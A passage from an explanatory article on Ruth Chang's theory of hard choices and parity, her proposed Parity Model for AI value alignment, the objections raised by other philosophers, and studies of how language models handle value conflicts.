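### Military commanders

The Oxford Faculty of Law also describes a second project, then at an early stage, with senior military leaders from the US Department of Defense and the UK Ministry of Defence. Bryce Goodman, a philosopher and the Department of Defense's chief innovation officer, leads the project. Chang's chapter cites his argument that hard choices set a "hard limit" on building AI that makes decisions. The other members include Russell, whose approach Chang criticised in 2021; Ryan Lowe, a computer scientist formerly of OpenAI; and Aaron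 "Blair" Wilcox of the Army War College.

The group plans to develop personalised algorithms that recognise the hard choices senior commanders face in war games and field operations. The algorithms would help each commander work through these choices by reference to values rather than preferences or command protocols. The group also hopes to find out how British and American commanders differ in making decisions.

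A commander's commitment can decide what happens to soldiers and civilians who had no part in it, whereas someone who commits to a career in philosophy mainly shapes their own life. Chang does think institutions can make commitments, and she told Yeoh that a hospital could commit to treating premature babies, or a court to giving weight to a defendant's poverty. But a hospital or court is accountable for its policy as an institution, and an algorithm fitted to one officer's values would need some comparable check.

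### Regulation and the direction of AI

In her 2020 reply to Sunstein, Chang said that computer scientists and academics agreed on the urgent need to regulate AI, and that academics had a moral duty to help. She has not withdrawn this view, but she now thinks regulation is not enough on its own. She told the Oxford Faculty of Law that law is often "too slow and reactive" to keep up with the technology. According to Cheng, Chang added at her 2025 colloquium that regulation focuses on risks, which are hard to foresee while technology and institutions are changing so quickly.

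She has a similar complaint about developers' repairs, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a system further using people's ratings of its answers. She called both regulation and these repairs "ad hoc guardrails" that cannot prevent anyone from creating misaligned AI in the first place. She would instead change the design and build "small AI", specialised systems that each deal with one distinct kind of evaluative problem. Yeoh suggested to her that small systems would probably always be in the minority beside those of the largest companies.

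In *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she says that "we are definitely going to get AI misalignment" on the present course, and that the fix will be expensive but possible. Asked what she would tell Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, she said that the fundamental structure of the models is wrong. She thinks developers should correct models that don't recognize parity, whatever the cost, just as they would obviously correct models that could never treat two options as equally good. Companies may not pay that cost unless they are forced to, most obviously by regulation, so her proposal may need the law more than her remarks suggest.

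She also said that she was working on only "a very small part" of the alignment problem. A small part can still be necessary, as she had called her fix, but this is a much more modest claim than the one in her 2021 essay. The interviewer asked whether a machine that ignored parity would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang compared it to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. None of the choices need be bad, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted. This is a good reason for people to make their own hard choices, but it does not answer the interviewer's question, because it does not show that the machine would get easy cases wrong. The harm it describes is also the loss of a say in one's own life, rather than a takeover of the world.

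Her next large public lecture on AI after the Dublin series was the Myint Zan Law and Philosophy Lecture at the Australian National University in Canberra. ANU's *Artificial Intelligence and Value Alignment* lists her as the speaker for 19 August 2026. According to the abstract, progress towards systems that recognise hard choices was "already underway", both in symbolic form, which relies on explicit rules, and with large language models. By early December 2026, however, the grant appeared to have produced no published results.

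## The Parity Model: what she proposes for AI, and the objections

Chang thinks AI designers make two basic mistakes about value, one about what a system aims at and the other about how it weighs its aims against each other. She intends the Parity Model to correct both. Her team has published no results, so readers can judge the model only by her reasoning and her descriptions of how it would work.

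### Stand-ins for values

Chang illustrates the first mistake, the values proxy, with a firm's hiring algorithm that matches CVs with those of its current staff. "Best candidate" is an evaluative idea, but a computer works with non-evaluative facts, so the designers use similarity to current staff as a substitute for merit.

The firm could look for a better proxy, but Chang holds that no non-evaluative proxy can track a value across a wide range of circumstances, as Cheng records. On this view, present designs guarantee misalignment in the long run, however impressive they look in the short run.

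The Finnish philosophers Laitinen and Sahlgren give her some support in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022), which lists ways in which differences in value don't match differences in fact. A tenth car adds far less to its owner's life than the first. A machine with one part missing may be worthless even if every other part is sound. Lying is usually bad, but it can be good in a game that depends on it.

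However, they also accept that two cases with all the same relevant facts must have the same value. If so, some function of the facts, however complicated, always gives the right value, and modern machine learning is good at learning complicated functions. Chang is right that simple proxies break down when circumstances change, but she has not shown that every proxy must.

### Trade-offs

A good employee is productive, reliable and morally decent, and the candidate who is best in one way may not be best in the others. Designers often give each quality a weight, add up the results, and adjust the weights until the output looks acceptable. Self-driving cars work in much the same way, according to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026). Their planning software scores each possible path on safety, comfort, progress and energy use, combines the scores into one number, and takes the path with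 the best total.

Ranking candidates by a single score assumes the trichotomy, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. One extra point decides between two candidates with the same score, but a small improvement to one does not decide between candidates who are on a par.

Some designers avoid weights by using Pareto optimisation, which discards an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in one. *The Specification Trap* (2025) calls this a real improvement on a single score, but the method does not pick out hard choices. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option is at least as good as the other in every respect, so the method keeps both, though nobody would find the choice hard. It also keeps equally good options and cannot tell them from options on a par.

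In her chapter for *AI Morality*, Chang grants that some sophisticated systems allow for uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness. She says that a machine is permitted to flip a coin in all three cases, but not when the options are on a par. The machine therefore needs a fourth possible result, with its own procedure.

### The hospital example

Chang gave her clearest public account of that procedure in her 2024 conversation with Yeoh, who had asked about health spending in Britain. He said that saving a premature baby can cost half a million to a million dollars, and treating a diabetic patient twenty to forty thousand. At those prices, saving one baby costs as much as treating 12 to 50 diabetic patients. A calculation based only on cost per year of life might always favour the diabetic patients, but Britain also consults the public on how to do the calculation, and it pays for premature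 babies' care.

Chang thought this was probably a hard choice. Combined with what she said at her 2025 colloquium, her answer gives the following design:

1. People work out what matters in the choice, and the system takes those values as its inputs.
2. The system deals with only one kind of evaluative problem, and other kinds get systems of their own.
3. It compares the options and can return any of four results: better, worse, equal or on a par.
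4. If the options are on a par, it stops and asks the hospital for input.
5. A committee reviews the information and commits, for example, to treating premature babies.
6. The system changes its algorithm by the smallest amount that makes treating the babies the better option.

The same choice is easy the next time it comes up. Another hospital could commit to its diabetic patients and end up with a different algorithm, and neither hospital would have made a mistake. Chang also mentions committing half the money to each group, but it is less clear how the last step would handle an even split, which does not rank one group above the other.

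### Who supplies the values?

*The Death of Philosophy at the Hands of Artificial Intelligence*, a polemic in the student newspaper The Dartmouth Review, attacks the first step. It is about a talk Chang gave at her old college. By its account, she suggested that a panel of experts judge job candidates for qualities such as loyalty and intelligence, so that a model could learn from those judgments. The writer says Chang does not understand machine learning and was unfamiliar with back-propagation, the standard way of training a neural network by tracing its errors back through its connections.

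The article argues mainly from a résumé-screening tool at Amazon that learned to discriminate against women. The writer blames the tool's computation rather than its data, because a human recruiter and the tool read the same résumés. But the tool had learned from Amazon's past hires, who were mostly men. A different computation trained to reproduce the same decisions could easily have picked up the same bias, so the example supports Chang.

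The writer's stronger objection is that the method takes too much human work. A panel can rate a set of résumés, but not anything like the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text for training language models. Chang's preference for small systems makes this less of a problem, though it also means giving up the general-purpose models that most people now use. A further difficulty, which the article does not raise, is that the system learns which candidates the panel called loyal, and the panel's label is also a stand-in for loyalty.

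Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designing an AI system itself involves hard choices. He cites a survey of more than twenty mathematical definitions of fairness. In a hiring system, for example, one definition requires that men and women have the same chance of a favourable result, while another requires only that good candidates of either sex have the same chance. Other researchers have proved that three attractive conditions for fairness cannot, in general, all hold at once. Goodman concludes that the definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one.

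The proof shows that the conditions conflict, but that doesn't establish parity, because one definition may be better for a particular job. Still, if Goodman is even sometimes right, people have to make commitments before the Parity Model starts running as well as when it stops.

### Finding options that are on a par

Goodman's "hard limit" is more of a problem for the third step. He argues that machine learning always needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about an outcome to one number, and that no such number can represent a hard choice. He concludes that AI cannot resolve hard choices and should not try. He also sees no obvious way to predict when someone will face one, because hardness depends on how the options compare, not on how important they are. Chang agrees that machines cannot resolve hard choices, but her design requires them to detect such choices,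 so it needs some other mathematics.

Little of that mathematics is public beyond the "approximate differences and approximate quotients" in her abstract for the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin. Approximate differences fit her account of parity as a difference that is greater than zero but favours neither option. Ordinary subtraction never gives that result, since 7 minus 5 favours the 7 and 5 minus 5 is zero, but an approximate difference might.

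The abstract defines neither term, and her interviews do not explain how the system would combine differences on several values, how far apart two options can be and still count as on a par, or how it would measure the "smallest" change to an algorithm. Without those details, outsiders cannot check whether the model detects parity or just treats close scores as ties.

Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that detection is practical, because parity is not transitive, as in the example of the two pies and the sorbet. They think a system would have to learn parity as a fact about pairs, from new kinds of data. A set of 100 candidates can be scored with 100 numbers but contains 4,950 pairs. They conclude that if Chang is right about value, this is a problem for machines.

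Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, suggests a way round this, drawing on work by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. The machine would contain several scoring systems with slightly different weights, and it would report a hard choice whenever they gave different options the top score. Wang's example is choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings.

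In an invented example, Lisbon gets 8 for cost and 4 for architecture, and Barcelona gets 4 and 8. A scorer that puts 55% of the weight on cost ranks Lisbon higher, by 6.2 to 5.8, and one that puts 45% on cost ranks Barcelona higher by the same margin. If Lisbon becomes slightly cheaper and its cost score rises to 8.2, both scorers rank it above the original Lisbon, but the second still ranks Barcelona first, by 6.2 to 5.89. With only two sets of weights in the machine, the choice therefore stays hard after a small improvement, as Chang says it should.

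Wang has proposed this concept but not built it. Someone would still have to decide which weights are reasonable. But Chang has said she is sympathetic to Rabinowicz's account of parity, so she may be able to use something like it.

### Stopping to ask

Chang says that at a hard choice "a machine should halt its processing and await human input". Wang objects that this can defeat the purpose of the machine. People build self-driving cars so they don't have to drive, and a car that handed over every hard choice would be useless and dangerous. Wang thinks the same is probably true of automated trading and some military and medical systems.

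Chang's chapter offers a partial reply. She says that flipping a coin between options on a par is never "intrinsically" permissible, meaning permissible because of how the options compare. She contrasts this with extrinsic grounds, such as saving time. If a car has only half a second to act, that is a very good extrinsic ground for picking arbitrarily. But if she allows that, she has to soften her claim to Yeoh that these machines can never be fully autonomous.

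Wang also asks why machines need to recognise hard choices, since people have long let ordinary computer programs make decisions without this ability. Wang's answer is better than any in Chang's public remarks. Many AI systems learn what people value from what they choose. Someone who books a holiday in Lisbon may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and formed a preference by thinking about it. The booking looks the same in each case. A system that assumes every choice reflects an existing preference will learn preferences that people never had. The problem is less serious with ordinary programs because they usually have narrower tasks and closer supervision.

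Wang also objects that Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons, and no existing AI responds to reasons. This objection matters less, because the reasons in the example are the hospital's. An AI can detect a hard choice without responding to those reasons itself, just as a smoke alarm can detect a fire without understanding why fires are bad.

### Committing, and changing the algorithm

Laitinen and Sahlgren agree with Chang that robots cannot commit, since they have no will or authority. They doubt that designers can commit for users in advance, just as nobody can make a meeting's decision before the meeting is held. A user could commit if, say, a delivery robot stopped and phoned for instructions, but then the robot would no longer be fully autonomous. The hospital is a much easier case for Chang, because its committee has the authority and the time to decide.

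They also point out that a commitment can create new hard choices. If the committee commits to treating one premature baby over 20 diabetic patients, it has not said whether the baby comes before 25 or 30. At some number the choice may become hard again, and the hospital would then have to call the committee back.

Making the smallest change to the algorithm does not solve this. The system could give more weight to babies' lives in general, but that might also change how it compares babies with cancer patients. Or it could add an exception for this one pair of options, which looks like a smaller change but would lead to many more requests. Chang might welcome those requests, since she regards each hard choice as an opportunity, but a hospital buys such a system partly to reduce the time its staff spend in meetings.

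### Why the machine should not choose for us

A system that had watched a committee for long enough might predict its commitments and stop asking. Chang replied to this objection at her 2025 colloquium. In her example, Harry, Tom and Dick are on a par as partners, and someone who commits to Harry makes him the best person to spend their life with. A machine might correctly predict that commitment, but the three men are still on a par until the person makes it, so a machine that acts on the prediction acts on a reason that does not yet exist.

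This depends on her theory that commitments create reasons, and people who reject the theory will see little wrong with an accurate prediction. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, relies on the same theory but puts more weight on what people would lose. He says an algorithm that settled hard choices would be easy to write, but anyone who used it would give up the power to shape who they are.

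A simpler objection is that a machine does no harm by picking one of two options if neither is better. Chang's comparison with overbearing parents, from her Cherwell interview, applies here, since a child can lose a say in their own life even if the parents always choose well. She also holds that ranking options that are on a par distorts their value, and that acting on the distortion at scale amounts to misalignment.

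The comparison works well for careers and marriages, but less well for hiring, where the rejected candidate has no more say if a committee decides than if a machine does. For such cases the point about scale is more promising, though Chang has not developed it. Suppose a thousand firms each choose between two kinds of candidate who are on a par. Their committees will commit in different ways, and both kinds will find work. If all the firms use one system that always ranks the first kind slightly higher, the second kind will never be hired. Each decision would be defensible on its own, but the overall result would be very unfair.

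### Do language models leave no room for hard choices?

Chang writes in her chapter that current technological design "makes no room for hard choices". This is wrong as a claim about what language models can say. A 2026 model asked to compare a career in law with one in philosophy can answer that neither is better and that they are not equally good. Wang makes this objection to both Chang and Goodman, though Goodman wrote before ChatGPT came out. Chang's team has been using language models to spot hard choices in its prototype app.

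Wang still thinks that an AI model that calls a choice hard is only predicting what people would say. That could be enough for the Parity Model if the AI identifies the right choices as hard, but recent tests suggest that AI models do not yet do this reliably.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The models gave one of those answers in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons. Tests that force a choice do not show these answers. In concrete dilemmas, some Llama models mostly chose a side, while small Mistral models almost never did. A system that flags nearly every choice is not much more useful than one that flags none, and "Depends" may only mean that the model lacks information.

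Other models are too decisive. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues presented nine models with pairs of patients who needed the same kidney. The models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to flip a coin. Chang would approve of their not flipping a coin, but not of their simply naming a winner. When there was no coin-flip option, people went against the majority choice 17% of the time, while the tabulated models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. Further training on a small set of human decisions made models express indecision more often, but their pattern of indecision still did not match people's.

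Models can also describe a conflict well and then give recommendations that don't reflect it. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found that models usually mentioned values on both sides of a clinical decision, yet their recommendations stayed highly consistent. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compared people and leading models on ten conflicts between values. The human majorities ranged from 52% to 74%, but on the conflicts where most of the models' answers matched the human majority, 87% to 99% of their answers did. These figures are what one would expect if the worry about scale is justified, though a divided public does not prove that two options are on a par.

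When models do waver, they may not be responding to the values at stake. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models judge which of two moral violations was worse. In 26 of 30 sets, reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one. The researchers had turned off step-by-step reasoning, so the models may do better in normal use.

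Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that a mixture of several consistent rankings often explained a model's contradictory choices better than one noisy ranking. The mixture seems similar to Wang's group of disagreeing scorers. The finding is poor evidence that a model has detected parity, however, because some models showed the same pattern when asked which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, a question with a correct answer.

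Wang knew of no study showing that a language model can tell hard choices from equality or uncertainty. The small-improvement argument suggests a way to test this. Researchers could ask a model to compare two careers, then add $100 to one salary and ask again. They could repeat the test with pairs that are equally good and pairs about which the model lacks information. If the model could distinguish the three kinds of pair regardless of the order of the options, it could detect hard choices, as the Parity Model requires, without the new architecture Chang calls for.
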